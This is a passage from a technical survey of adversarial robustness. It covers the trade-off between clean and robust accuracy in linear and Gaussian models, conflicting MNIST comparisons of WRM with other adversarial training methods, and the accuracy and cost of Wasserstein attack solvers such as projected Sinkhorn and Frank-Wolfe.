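Moving an input a distance r in its worst direction increases its absolute prediction error by r‖θ‖₂. The adversary does best by moving each input a distance proportional to its existing error. This raises the root mean squared error by exactly ε‖θ‖₂, so models with larger weights are easier to attack.

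Consider a single feature with variance 1, a true weight of 1, noise with variance 1, and ε = 0.5:

| Weight θ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.250 |
| 0.800 | 1.040 | 2.016 |
| 0.600 | 1.160 | 1.896 |
| 0.423 | 1.333 | 1.866 |
| 0.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The Pareto curve runs from θ = 1 to θ = 0.423, below which both risks rise. Shrinking θ from 1 to 0.8 raises the standard risk by only 0.04 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.234. Shrinking it from 0.6 to 0.423 raises the standard risk by 0.173 and lowers the adversarial risk by only 0.03. The first gains in robustness add little standard risk because the standard risk is flat around its minimum, while the adversarial risk is already falling there.

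With several features, Mehrabi and colleagues show that every model on the curve is either zero or has the form

θ = (Σ + tI)⁻¹v

where Σ is the matrix E[xxᵀ], v is the average of yx, and t ≥ 0 depends on ε and on the weight given to each risk. This is ridge regression, a standard method for shrinking weights, with t as the amount of shrinkage. The curve becomes longer as ε grows. Unlimited data can't remove the trade-off, since the formulas already use the true distribution.

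This trade-off depends on the adversary's ability to choose the direction of the perturbation. In high dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to θ and hardly changes the prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that in Gaussian linear regression, the loss in clean accuracy due to robustness vanishes as the dimension grows if the model must withstand only most perturbations, but not if it must withstand all of them.

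### Where the trade-off vanishes

Mehrabi and colleagues next consider two classes of Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier predicts the sign of xᵀθ. The trade-off vanishes in this setting if the adversary's distance is the ℓ2 norm and Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1.

An input's signed ℓ2 distance from the decision boundary is yxᵀθ/‖θ‖₂, which is positive if the classifier is right. With identity covariance, this distance is normally distributed with variance 1 for every θ, so θ affects only its mean, μᵀθ/‖θ‖₂. Raising the mean shifts the whole distribution up, which lowers both risks. The mean is highest when θ points along μ, so that direction minimizes both.

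The trade-off returns under an ℓ∞ limit, where the distance to the boundary is yxᵀθ/‖θ‖₁. If μ = (2, 0.5) and Σ is still the identity, weights of (2, 0.5) give a clean error of 2.0%, compared with 2.3% for (1, 0). But with a pointwise limit of 1, their robust error is higher, at 19.8% compared with 15.9%.

Unequal variances can also bring it back, even with the ℓ2 norm. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses the fact that, against a pointwise ℓ2 limit R smaller than ‖μ‖₂, the best possible classifier of any kind is linear with weights

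w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖w‖₂ = R

When Σ is the identity, w points along μ for every τ. When the variances differ, a larger τ changes the direction. Suppose the first feature has mean 2y and variance 1, the second has mean 0.3y and variance 0.01, and R = 1:

| Classifier | Ratio of weights, first to second | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs (τ = 0) | 1 : 15 | 0.02% | Nearly 100% |
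| Best against the adversary (τ ≈ 0.91) | 1 : 0.31 | 1.8% | 14.8% |

The second feature is more accurate, but its class means are only 0.6 apart, so the adversary can easily reverse it. It corresponds to the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Kumano proves that the trade-off occurs whenever μ has components along directions with at least two different variances.

Mehrabi and colleagues find the rest of the classification curve by minimising weighted sums of the two risks. They justify this by stating that the zero-one loss is convex in θ. This is false, so the method could miss parts of the curve. Their result for the identity matrix doesn't depend on this step.

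Their third setting is regression with random features, which is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The target is a random quadratic function of ten inputs. Increasing the width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but didn't shorten the Pareto curve. The calculation uses an approximation that is accurate only for small ε.

### Choosing the radius

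With limited data, some robustness can improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the sample was small but reduced it as the sample grew. Shrinkage is a simple explanation. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the estimate has a sampling variance of 0.25. Multiplying the estimate by 0.8, the best factor in this case, reduces its expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. With four times as much data, the variance falls to 0.0625 and the best factor rises to about 0.94. The best radius should therefore get smaller as the data set grows.

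How fast the distance limit should shrink as the sample size n grows depends on its purpose. If the Wasserstein ball has to contain the true distribution, the limit can fall only as n^(−1/d) for d > 2 features, the same slow rate as in Kim and Kwon's general bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) uses a limit that falls as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Earlier work had shown that, for large n, a ball of this size is likely to contain at least one distribution whose best model is also the best for the true distribution.

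Aolaritei and colleagues study linear regression in which the number of features d and the number of examples n grow in a fixed ratio. With uncorrelated Gaussian features, the squared error of the estimated weights approaches a limit, which they compute by solving optimisation problems with at most four scalar variables. A researcher who knows the noise level and the distribution of the true weights can therefore plot this error against the radius and choose the best radius without training a model for each candidate.

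In the simulations, a tenth of the true weights were non-zero and there were 0.8 features per example. The predicted curve closely matched the average of five runs with as few as 500 features. It also located the best radius when the features followed Bernoulli or Poisson distributions.

This radius is best for clean prediction, because in this model the error in the weights is also the excess clean error. A developer who expects attacks may want a larger radius. Aolaritei and colleagues list the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy under a Wasserstein adversary as an open problem in this high-dimensional setting.

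### Matching the regulariser to the attack

A regulariser is a term in the training loss that penalises large weights, and the choice of norm also affects the trade-off. For a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the score xᵀw by up to ε‖w‖₁. A weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 spread equally over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 norm of 55.4, so an adversary with ε = 8/255 can move the score by 1.74. If all the weight is on one pixel value, the adversary can move the score by only 0.031. An ℓ1 regulariser penalises the first classifier more than the second, while an ℓ2 regulariser penalises them equally.

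Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the resulting errors for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, again with n and d growing in proportion. They use regularisers of the form Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r and tune the strength separately for each r. With one example per feature and no adversary, r = 2 is best. As the ℓ∞ limit grows, the best r moves smoothly towards 1, and for a range of limits a value between 1 and 2 is better than either. The ℓ1 regulariser has its largest advantage over ℓ2 when data are scarce and the limit is large. With scarce data, the advantage comes from the boundary error, which approaches zero only for r = 1.

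Part of a measured trade-off may therefore come from a poorly matched regulariser. In linear models, gradient descent without an explicit regulariser acts much like ℓ2 regularisation, which is poorly suited to ℓ∞ attacks. In deep networks, the architecture, optimiser and stopping time also regularise implicitly, but no comparable calculation shows which norm this regularisation corresponds to.

### From linear models to deep networks

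Proofs in the linear and Gaussian models show that a trade-off can be unavoidable because some features predict well but can be reversed by small changes. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this mechanism in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training used only the more strongly correlated ones.

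The size of the trade-off doesn't carry over to deep networks, because it depends on the assumed means, variances and norms, and nobody knows the equivalent quantities for photographs. Mehrabi and colleagues' curves also apply only to the types of model studied, so a more flexible model might do better on both risks. The scale of the attack matters too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that leave the true label unchanged, and notes that the limit on attack size has to grow with dimension at one particular rate, because the attacks become too weak to matter if it grows more slowly and can flip any label if it grows faster.

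Later theory allows correlated features but still relies on Gaussian data. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) follows training step by step on two Gaussian classes with a general covariance matrix. Kumano's theorems cover multilayer transformers that use a simplified, linear form of attention and learn a new two-class task from labelled examples in their input.

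Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention, which the theorems don't cover, and tested them on image classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the typical variation between runs.

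## Small controlled comparisons on handwritten digits

In late 2017, two research groups used MNIST to compare the penalty method WRM with other ways of training on worst-case inputs. WRM resisted attacks best in one study but did worse than most of the other methods in the other study. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi described WRM in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, written for the same workshop at which Staib and Jegelka introduced FDRO and FWDRO, their one-step and multi-step Frank-Wolfe methods.

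Both studies trained a small network with three layers of convolutional filters (8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 pixels) and one fully connected layer, and both gave every iterative solver 15 steps. They differed in how they set the adversaries' budgets.

### WRM against rivals with a matched budget

Sinha and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and one against each of four adversaries: FGM, IFGM, PGD (which the paper calls "PGM") and WRM. FGM is the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM, and IFGM is the iterated version of FGM. All the networks had smooth ELU activations.

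WRM's penalty γ was 0.04 times the mean ℓ2 norm of the training images. That norm is 9.21, so γ was about 0.37. An earlier version of the paper gives the factors as 0.3 and 1.24, which have nearly the same product. The other adversaries needed a limit ε instead of a penalty, and Sinha and colleagues matched the two as follows:

1. Train a network with WRM at the chosen γ.
2. Run the penalised adversary on every training image and record the squared ℓ2 distance that each image moves.
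3. Average these values to get the achieved budget ρ̂.
4. Train the other networks with a pointwise ℓ2 limit of ε = √ρ̂.

For example, if half the images moved by 1 and half by 2, ρ̂ would be 2.5 and every competing method would get a limit of about 1.58.

All the methods kept at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks, the four robust networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM did best against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. FGM and IFGM attacks gave the same pattern. WRM led even though the attacks used the other methods' solvers. Training with WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods.

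A second test measured how far a penalised adversary moved the test images for each network. The average squared distances differed by orders of magnitude, and WRM's network had the smallest average at almost every penalty. Sinha and colleagues concluded that WRM protects a network by shrinking the loss gradients near each image. This test is weaker evidence than the PGD attacks because it used the same kind of adversary that WRM trained against.

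They also lowered the penalty until each network misread a handwritten 8. IFGM's network then read it as a 2, PGD's as a 0, and the other three as a 3. They judged that WRM's mistakes consistently looked reasonable to a person because the attack had made the digit resemble another one. They showed this for only a few digits.

### Whether the match was fair

The matching rule may have favoured WRM in two ways. First, WRM's adversary shares its budget across images, so it can raise the average loss more than a pointwise adversary can, even when ε² equals ρ̂. Second, Sinha and colleagues computed ρ̂ on the finished WRM network. If the gradients halved during training, WRM's adversary would have started with moves about twice as long as ε, while the other methods trained at ε throughout. Repeating the comparison with slightly larger limits for the other methods would show how much of WRM's lead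 came from the matching rule.

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with competing methods trained under an ℓ∞ limit, which required a different way of matching budgets. For each image that WRM's adversary altered, they recorded the largest change to any pixel, then set ε to the average of these values. This rule gives the competing methods a much larger budget. If WRM's adversary changes 40 pixels by 0.2 each, the ℓ2 distance is 1.26. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 allows a competing method to change all 784 pixels by that amount, for an ℓ2 distance of 5.6.

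With a small training budget, WRM performed about as well as these other methods. With a large budget, WRM was more accurate on clean images and against small attacks in both norms, but less accurate against large attacks, especially ℓ∞ attacks. This fits the matching rule, since the other methods had trained on much larger changes. The trends were similar when WRM used a squared ℓ∞ cost instead of a squared ℓ2 cost, and the proximal algorithm instead of gradient ascent.

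Two further tests varied WRM's penalty, γ. In the first, Sinha and colleagues halved γ to about 0.18 and again matched the other methods' ℓ2 limits. The differences between the methods shrank at this penalty, which was too small to keep the inner problem concave for many of the images. In the second, they trained WRM networks at several penalties and tested them all against one fixed adversary. Each further reduction in γ brought a smaller gain in robustness. They attribute this to the inner problem becoming harder to solve, though the gains would probably also level off once the training adversary was stronger than the test adversary.

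### FDRO and FWDRO at a limit of 0.1

Staib and Jegelka trained six networks. One had no adversary, one used WRM, and the other four used an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1. FGSM and its iterated version, IFGSM (essentially signed PGD), applied this budget to each image separately. FDRO and FWDRO shared it across images, with p = 2.

Under IFGSM attacks at ℓ∞ limits up to about 0.2, the IFGSM-trained network made the fewest errors. FGSM and FWDRO came next, with similar results, followed by FDRO and WRM, which were also close to each other. The ordinary network did worst.

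For WRM, they tried nine penalties between 0.0001 and 1 and kept 0.001, which performed best. They also tried WRM with an ℓ∞ cost, which performed poorly. The main WRM run used an ℓ2 cost, so the ℓ∞ attack might have put WRM at a disadvantage. To check, they repeated the test with ℓ2 attacks at distances up to about 2. The order hardly changed. IFGSM still did best, followed by FGSM and FWDRO, and WRM lagged behind. A penalty of 0.001 was again the best of the nine.

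Staib and Jegelka had proved that an adversary with a shared budget is at least as strong as a pointwise one, so they found it curious that pointwise training did so well. They suggest that their algorithms may not have found the worst distribution, or that training may have traded higher loss under pointwise attacks for resistance to the stronger shared adversary.

The results fit both explanations. FWDRO searches more thoroughly than FDRO and did better, which suggests that incomplete optimisation was part of the problem. But the attack also gave every image the same perturbation limit, as FGSM and IFGSM had done in training, whereas the shared-budget adversary had perturbed some images more than others.

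Staib and Jegelka ran a test relevant to the second explanation, training FDRO with orders p = 2, 3, 4 and 7 for ten passes through the data. As p grew, the distances allowed for individual images clustered more tightly around 0.1, as the theory predicts, and FDRO's robustness approached that of FGSM. The comparison with FGSM is inexact because FGSM used batches of 256 and FDRO used 512, so FGSM made about twice as many parameter updates.

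Batch size had a large effect on FDRO, which the researchers trained with batches of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 images. Training was considerably more stable with larger batches, and small batches led to poor accuracy even on clean test images. The researchers suspect that small batches spread the budget too slowly across the training set.

### Testing the possible causes of the disagreement

| Setting | Sinha and colleagues | Staib and Jegelka |
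|---|---|---|
| WRM's penalty γ | About 0.37 | 0.001, the best of nine values |
| Rivals' training limit | ℓ2, matched to WRM's achieved budget | ℓ∞, fixed at 0.1 |
| Activation | ELU for all methods | ELU for WRM, ReLU for the rest |
| Largest ℓ∞ attack in the main plots | About 0.2 | About 0.2 |
| Largest ℓ2 attack in the main plots | About 2.3 | About 2 |
| Most robust method | WRM | IFGSM |

The attack's norm can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and each group's ranking was the same under both.

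The two groups tested similar ranges of attack sizes. Sinha and colleagues divided attack sizes by the mean norm of the images, so the 0.25 at the end of their ℓ2 axis is a distance of about 2.3. The groups differed in how large these attacks were compared with the changes seen in training.

Staib and Jegelka gave WRM the ELU activations that its inventors recommend and trained it with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, because this helped with stability. The other networks used ReLU and plain stochastic gradient descent. Their comparison therefore changes the adversary, the activation and the optimiser at once. The ELU activations may also have made the test attack more effective against WRM, because gradients are a better guide for an attack when the network is smooth. No experiment in either paper separates these effects.

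WRM, FWDRO, FGSM and IFGSM all used batches of 128, so batch size does not explain why WRM fell behind the other three. It may have hurt FDRO's results, because FDRO used batches of 512 and so made only about 2,900 parameter updates in 25 passes through the data, while the others made about 11,700.

The largest numerical difference is in the penalty γ. Staib and Jegelka's value was roughly 370 times smaller than the first study's, if both groups scaled the loss the same way.

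By a rough calculation, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 barely restrains the adversary. Two images of average norm are at most 2 × 9.21 = 18.4 apart, so the penalty for turning one into the other is at most 0.001 × 18.4², or about 0.34. If they show different digits and the network classifies both correctly, making this change while keeping the original label raises the cross-entropy to at least 0.693. An exact adversary could therefore increase its objective by replacing a confidently recognised 3 with an 8 and keeping the label "3". The gradient at a confidently recognised image is close to zero, so if the inner problem were concave, its maximum would be near that image. The inner problem therefore can't be concave, and WRM's guarantee does not apply.

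Training still worked, presumably because 15 gradient steps stopped far short of the maximum. Suppose the loss is linear with slope g and the step size is 1. At γ = 0.001, the best move is 500g, but 15 steps cover only 14.8g, close to the 15g they would cover with no penalty. At γ = 0.37, the best move is about 1.36g, and the solver reaches it. The number and size of the steps probably limited the adversary in the second study more than the penalty did.

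This comparison depends on how the loss was scaled. If Staib and Jegelka's code averaged the loss over a batch of 128 but summed the distances, the effective penalty would be 0.128, only about three times smaller than 0.37. That is still below 0.18, the value at which concavity failed for over 10% of the images in the first study.

Staib and Jegelka tried nine penalties for WRM, including 0.3, which is close to the 0.37 in the first study. A much smaller penalty gave better results against their attacks. The search also gave WRM an advantage, since their description mentions no similar tuning for the other methods, but WRM still lagged. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain its result.

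### Guarantees and useful robustness

A later appendix helps to explain why the search favoured a small penalty. In the revision of May 2020, Sinha and colleagues trained MNIST networks at penalties from 1 to 10 million and computed an upper bound on the curvature of each network's loss. A penalty above this bound guarantees a concave inner problem. The table gives results for networks without extra regularisation, under ℓ∞ PGD attacks:

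| Training | Bound on curvature | Error on clean images | Error at ε = 0.05 | Error at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.97 million | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| WRM, γ = 1 | 1.23 million | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| WRM, γ = 100 | 1.81 million | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% |
| WRM, γ = 10 million | 1.97 million | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |

Only the network with γ = 1 gained much robustness, and its penalty was over a million times too small for the guarantee. It still misclassified almost half the digits under attacks limited to 0.10, the budget Staib and Jegelka's other adversaries had during training. Tuning γ for the best results against attacks up to 0.2 would favour a smaller value.

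Heavier regularisation lowered the bound but made the networks less accurate. The strongest setting lowered the bound to about 800, so a penalty of 1,000 exceeded it. At that setting, the clean error was 11.5% and the error at ε = 0.05 was 43.6%, no better than the 43.3% of an equally regularised network with ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues could not easily find a setting that combined high clean accuracy, noticeable robustness and a penalty above the bound.

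Neither study's main comparison fell strictly within the proven range. The first study checked the curvature only at the training images, and some of those images failed the check.

### The most likely explanation

The difference in budgets probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Sinha and colleagues compared methods at a modest budget determined by WRM. Judging from the range of their plots, they gave the other methods an ℓ2 limit below about 1.9. Staib and Jegelka chose WRM's penalty separately and gave the other methods a larger budget in a different norm. Their ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.8 if every pixel changes by the full amount.

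The first study's appendix supports this reading. When the competing methods used a large ℓ∞ budget in training, they resisted large attacks better than WRM did, much as in the second study. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although the activation or the optimiser may also have had an effect.

A direct test would use the same activation and optimiser for all methods and compare them at several achieved budgets. The code repository *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (unrelated to the survey of the same name) could serve as a starting point. It implements WRM, FWDRO and a distributional form of PGD, and includes code for MNIST.

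### Limits of MNIST as a test

MNIST is too easy for measuring how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. If every method classifies at least 99% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, the best and the worst can differ by at most 100 images, or one percentage point. At that accuracy, chance gives each measurement a standard error of about 0.1 points. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, by comparison, robust training reduced clean accuracy by about eight points.

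Digits also allow an unusually simple defence, which is to round each pixel to black (0) or white (1). Most pixels are already close to one of these values, and a change of 0.1 or 0.2 leaves them on the same side of 0.5. A network can become more robust by learning to round, but rounding would destroy much of the detail in a photograph. A method may therefore do well on MNIST because of rounding, which doesn't carry over to other images.

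The attacks were also weak by later standards. Both groups used gradient attacks of at most 15 steps, so gradient masking could have hidden some harmful perturbations. Neither paper reports how much its results varied between training runs, which makes small gaps, such as the one between FGSM and FWDRO, hard to interpret.

The theory is also harder to apply to larger images. The 2020 revision by Sinha and colleagues adds tests with a 50-layer network on Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds. The curvature bound for the whole network was too loose to use, so they satisfied the theory's curvature condition by letting the adversary alter the features computed by a fixed, pretrained network and training only a small classifier on top. They also trained the whole network on altered pixels with γ = 1, without a guarantee, and found WRM competitive with the other methods.

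## Experiments on the strength and cost of the inner solver

To show how much the inner solver matters, an experiment has to change only the solver and keep the network and the budget fixed. Research on moving brightness between pixels comes closest to this. The first solver used in that research was so inexact that replacing it changed the measured robustness almost completely.

### Projected Sinkhorn

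Wong and colleagues attack an image with PGD. After each gradient step, the altered image w has to return to the nearest image within the permitted radius ε of the original x. This projection solves

minimise over z and Π: ½‖w − z‖²

subject to: the rows of Π sum to x, its columns sum to z, and Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≤ ε

Here z is the projected image, Πᵢⱼ is the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels in each of three colour channels, so a full plan has over three million entries. Wong and colleagues let brightness move only within its own channel and a 5×5 block around each pixel, which leaves 76,800 entries.

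A general-purpose solver would still be too slow to run at every PGD step. They therefore add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread brightness evenly, and solve the new problem with an algorithm called projected Sinkhorn:

1. Rescale the rows of the plan so that they sum to the original image.
2. Rescale the columns to match the current estimate of the projected image.
3. Adjust a price on transport to bring the plan's cost closer to the budget.
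4. Repeat until the values settle.

On CIFAR-10 this took 30 to 40 rounds of 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images. At that speed, 50 PGD steps take about 35 seconds per batch, or nearly five hours for one pass through the 50,000 training images.

Projected Sinkhorn always returns an image within the radius, but not the nearest one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) measures the error on two random vectors a distance of 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave it at a distance of 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn left it at 0.267 with an entropy weight of 0.001. A weight of 0.0001 improved this to 0.437 but took 205 rounds instead of 28, and a weight of 0.00005 caused numerical failure. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm pulled it in to a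 distance between 0.356 and 0.555. PGD repeats this pull after every step, so a search with small steps never gets far from the original image.

### Exact projection and a Frank-Wolfe step

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images. Each column of a plan sums to one pixel of the altered image, so the gradient for moving brightness from pixel i to pixel j is the loss gradient at pixel j. Searching over plans also makes the constraints much simpler. Checking a plan takes only a few sums, whereas Wu (2020) points out in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* that checking whether an image lies within the radius requires solving a large linear program.

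After a gradient step has produced a plan G, the exact projection searches for a price λ on transport:

1. Choose λ halfway between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Subtract λC from G. Replace each row with the nearest set of non-negative amounts that sum to the original pixel's brightness, which sorting the row makes easy to find.
3. If the plan costs more than the budget, make λ the new lower bound. Otherwise, make it the new upper bound.
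4. Repeat until the bounds almost meet.

The Frank-Wolfe step also requires finding a penalty per unit of transport, but the penalty alone may not determine the best plan. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6. Moving it one pixel raises the linearised loss by 2 per unit of brightness, and moving it two pixels raises the loss by 3 per unit. If the penalty is above 2, nothing moves. Between 1 and 2, all the brightness moves one pixel, which uses 0.6 units of transport (brightness times distance). Below 1, it all moves two pixels, which uses 1.2 units. A budget of 0.3 requires a penalty of exactly 2, at which staying and moving one pixel are equally good. The best plan moves half the brightness, but the penalty doesn't determine that share, and a small rounding error could move everything and exceed the budget.

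Wu and colleagues solve this by adding a small entropy term of their own. It divides each pixel's brightness among the possible destinations in proportion to exp((gain − λ × distance)/s), where s is the smoothing weight. Each value of λ then gives exactly one plan. In the example, λ = 2 moves half the brightness. The entropy term makes the linear step approximate, but the error is small at s = 0.001.

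Both solvers first divide the gradient by its largest entry. The upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier is then usually between 2 and 3, and halving the search interval 15 times narrows it to a width of about 0.0001.

### What the stronger attacks found

Wu and colleagues attacked the same ordinarily trained networks that Wong and colleagues had used, with clean accuracies of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on MNIST. The table gives accuracy under attack:

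| Solver | CIFAR-10, radius 0.001 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | MNIST, radius 0.1 | MNIST, radius 0.5 | Rounds per projection or linear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original smoothing | 93.0% | 85.7% | 96.5% | 40.1% | 33 (CIFAR-10), 80–92 (MNIST) |
| Projected Sinkhorn, less smoothing | 89.9% | 65.6% | 95.2% | Numerical failure | 79 (CIFAR-10), 110–116 (MNIST) |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3% | 3.4% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 15 |
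| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 3.7% | 67.5% | 0.1% | 15 |

A radius of 0.005 lets an attacker move 0.5% of an image's brightness by one pixel. Wong and colleagues needed a radius of 0.1, twenty times as large, to reduce the same kind of network to 3% accuracy.

The earlier attack, projected Sinkhorn, left most of its budget unused. In a check on 100 MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5, it moved the images an average distance of 0.110, compared with 0.445 for PGD with exact projection and 0.399 for Frank-Wolfe.

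The comparison slightly favours the earlier attack, projected Sinkhorn. Moving brightness between pixels can push a pixel above 1, the maximum permitted value, and ordinary clipping would reduce the total brightness. Wu and colleagues therefore corrected their own images with a slower projection at the end, which weakened their attacks. They had no efficient correction for projected Sinkhorn, so they allowed its images to exceed the limit. Without the correction, PGD with exact projection cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.2% at radius 0.005.

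PGD and Frank-Wolfe produced nearly equal results once each could solve its step accurately. On the first 100 ImageNet validation images, both reduced accuracy from 72% to 7% at radius 0.005, while projected Sinkhorn reduced it to 38.1%. PGD was slightly stronger on the smaller images but needed a well-chosen step size. Frank-Wolfe used a standard schedule throughout, and a better one might make it as strong as PGD. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that refined versions of Frank-Wolfe improve substantially on the basic method, especially under ℓ1 limits.

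The new solvers also took less time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, one round of the exact projection was five to seven times as fast as one round of projected Sinkhorn. Since the exact projection needs 15 rounds instead of 79 on CIFAR-10, a whole projection there should be roughly 26 to 37 times as fast. A round of the Frank-Wolfe step was two to three times faster than a round of the exact projection. These figures leave out the final correction, and they depend on the hardware. On a different graphics card, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than the exact projection on ImageNet.

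A third approach gives up some strength for speed. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) runs PGD on the flows of brightness between pixels, where projection takes less computation. With at most 30 iterations per attack, this method took about 1/160 as long as Wong and colleagues' method, but its adversarial examples were about 1.2 times as far from the originals.

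Solver error can also affect researchers' conclusions about the attacks. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations traced the shapes in the image and thought this was a property of Wasserstein attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the entropy term. When every pixel spreads its brightness evenly over its neighbours, the flows cancel in flat areas and remain only at edges. Wu and colleagues' own perturbations moved just a few pixels, and they could reproduce the outlines by increasing the smoothing.

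### The projection or the gradient step

Wu and colleagues changed both the projection and the gradient step. Projected Sinkhorn used only the signs of the gradient, while their PGD used its full values. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) kept a Sinkhorn-type projection and studied the gradient steps.

They attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist these attacks. At a radius where the original attack left 82% accuracy, larger steps reduced it to 55%. Following the gradient instead of its signs reduced it further, to 20%. The crude projection was therefore not the only weakness. Larger steps can partly overcome the inward pull, although Wu and colleagues ran into numerical overflow when they tried them.

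Run times on the MNIST test set separate the effects more clearly:

| Attack | Time | Average radius needed to fool an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 minutes | 0.443 |
| With a limit on pixel values | 78 minutes | 0.460 |
| The same, reusing earlier results | 38 minutes | 0.460 |
| The same, with the new gradient steps | 38 minutes | 0.135 |

The new steps cut the required radius by more than two thirds and took no extra time. The limit on pixel values was necessary because, as Hu and colleagues found, clipping could push an image outside the Wasserstein ball. With a strong attack and the original projection, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average.

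They also found a loophole in the original definition of the ball. Wong and colleagues compare images after scaling each image's pixel values to sum to 1, so a uniformly darker image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test digits. Hu and colleagues close the loophole by requiring total brightness to stay the same.

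### Training with each solver

A stronger attack on a trained network changes its measured robustness but not the network itself. To test whether training with a better solver produces a better network, Wu and colleagues trained networks with Frank-Wolfe and compared them with those Wong and colleagues had trained with projected Sinkhorn. The table uses a test radius of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST, and the version of the Sinkhorn attack with less smoothing.

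| Network | Clean accuracy | Under projected Sinkhorn | Under PGD with exact projection | Under Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
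| MNIST, trained with projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 93.8% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The two robust CIFAR-10 networks look equally good when evaluated only with projected Sinkhorn, but they differ by about 15 to 20 points under the stronger attacks. Training with Frank-Wolfe added this robustness without reducing clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points on MNIST.

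The weak solver had opposite effects on the two data sets. On CIFAR-10 it still raised the network's accuracy under the exact attack from 3.4% to 42.2%. On MNIST it left the network far more vulnerable than ordinary training had. Wu and colleagues think the MNIST network overfitted to the attack it was trained against.

The experiment doesn't isolate the solver's effect, because the training budgets also differed. Wong and colleagues let the radius grow from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1 to 2.1 on MNIST, while Wu and colleagues fixed it at 0.005 and 0.3. Wu and colleagues' solver may have helped partly by making a small, realistic budget usable. With a large budget, a strong solver can make training fail, as theirs did on MNIST at radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

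The Frank-Wolfe column also has a weakness. On the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST network, accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5. This is impossible for an exact attack, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. The final correction of pixel values had weakened the attack. Without the correction, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

On CIFAR-10, the Frank-Wolfe-trained network did 5.8 points better under Frank-Wolfe than under PGD, while the ordinary network's results differed by only 0.3 points. Training with an accurate solver may therefore still produce some resistance specific to that solver.

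### Gradient signs and catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in one-step training, is a similar failure. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, show that it can be detected with little computation from the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation a Frank-Wolfe attack produces.

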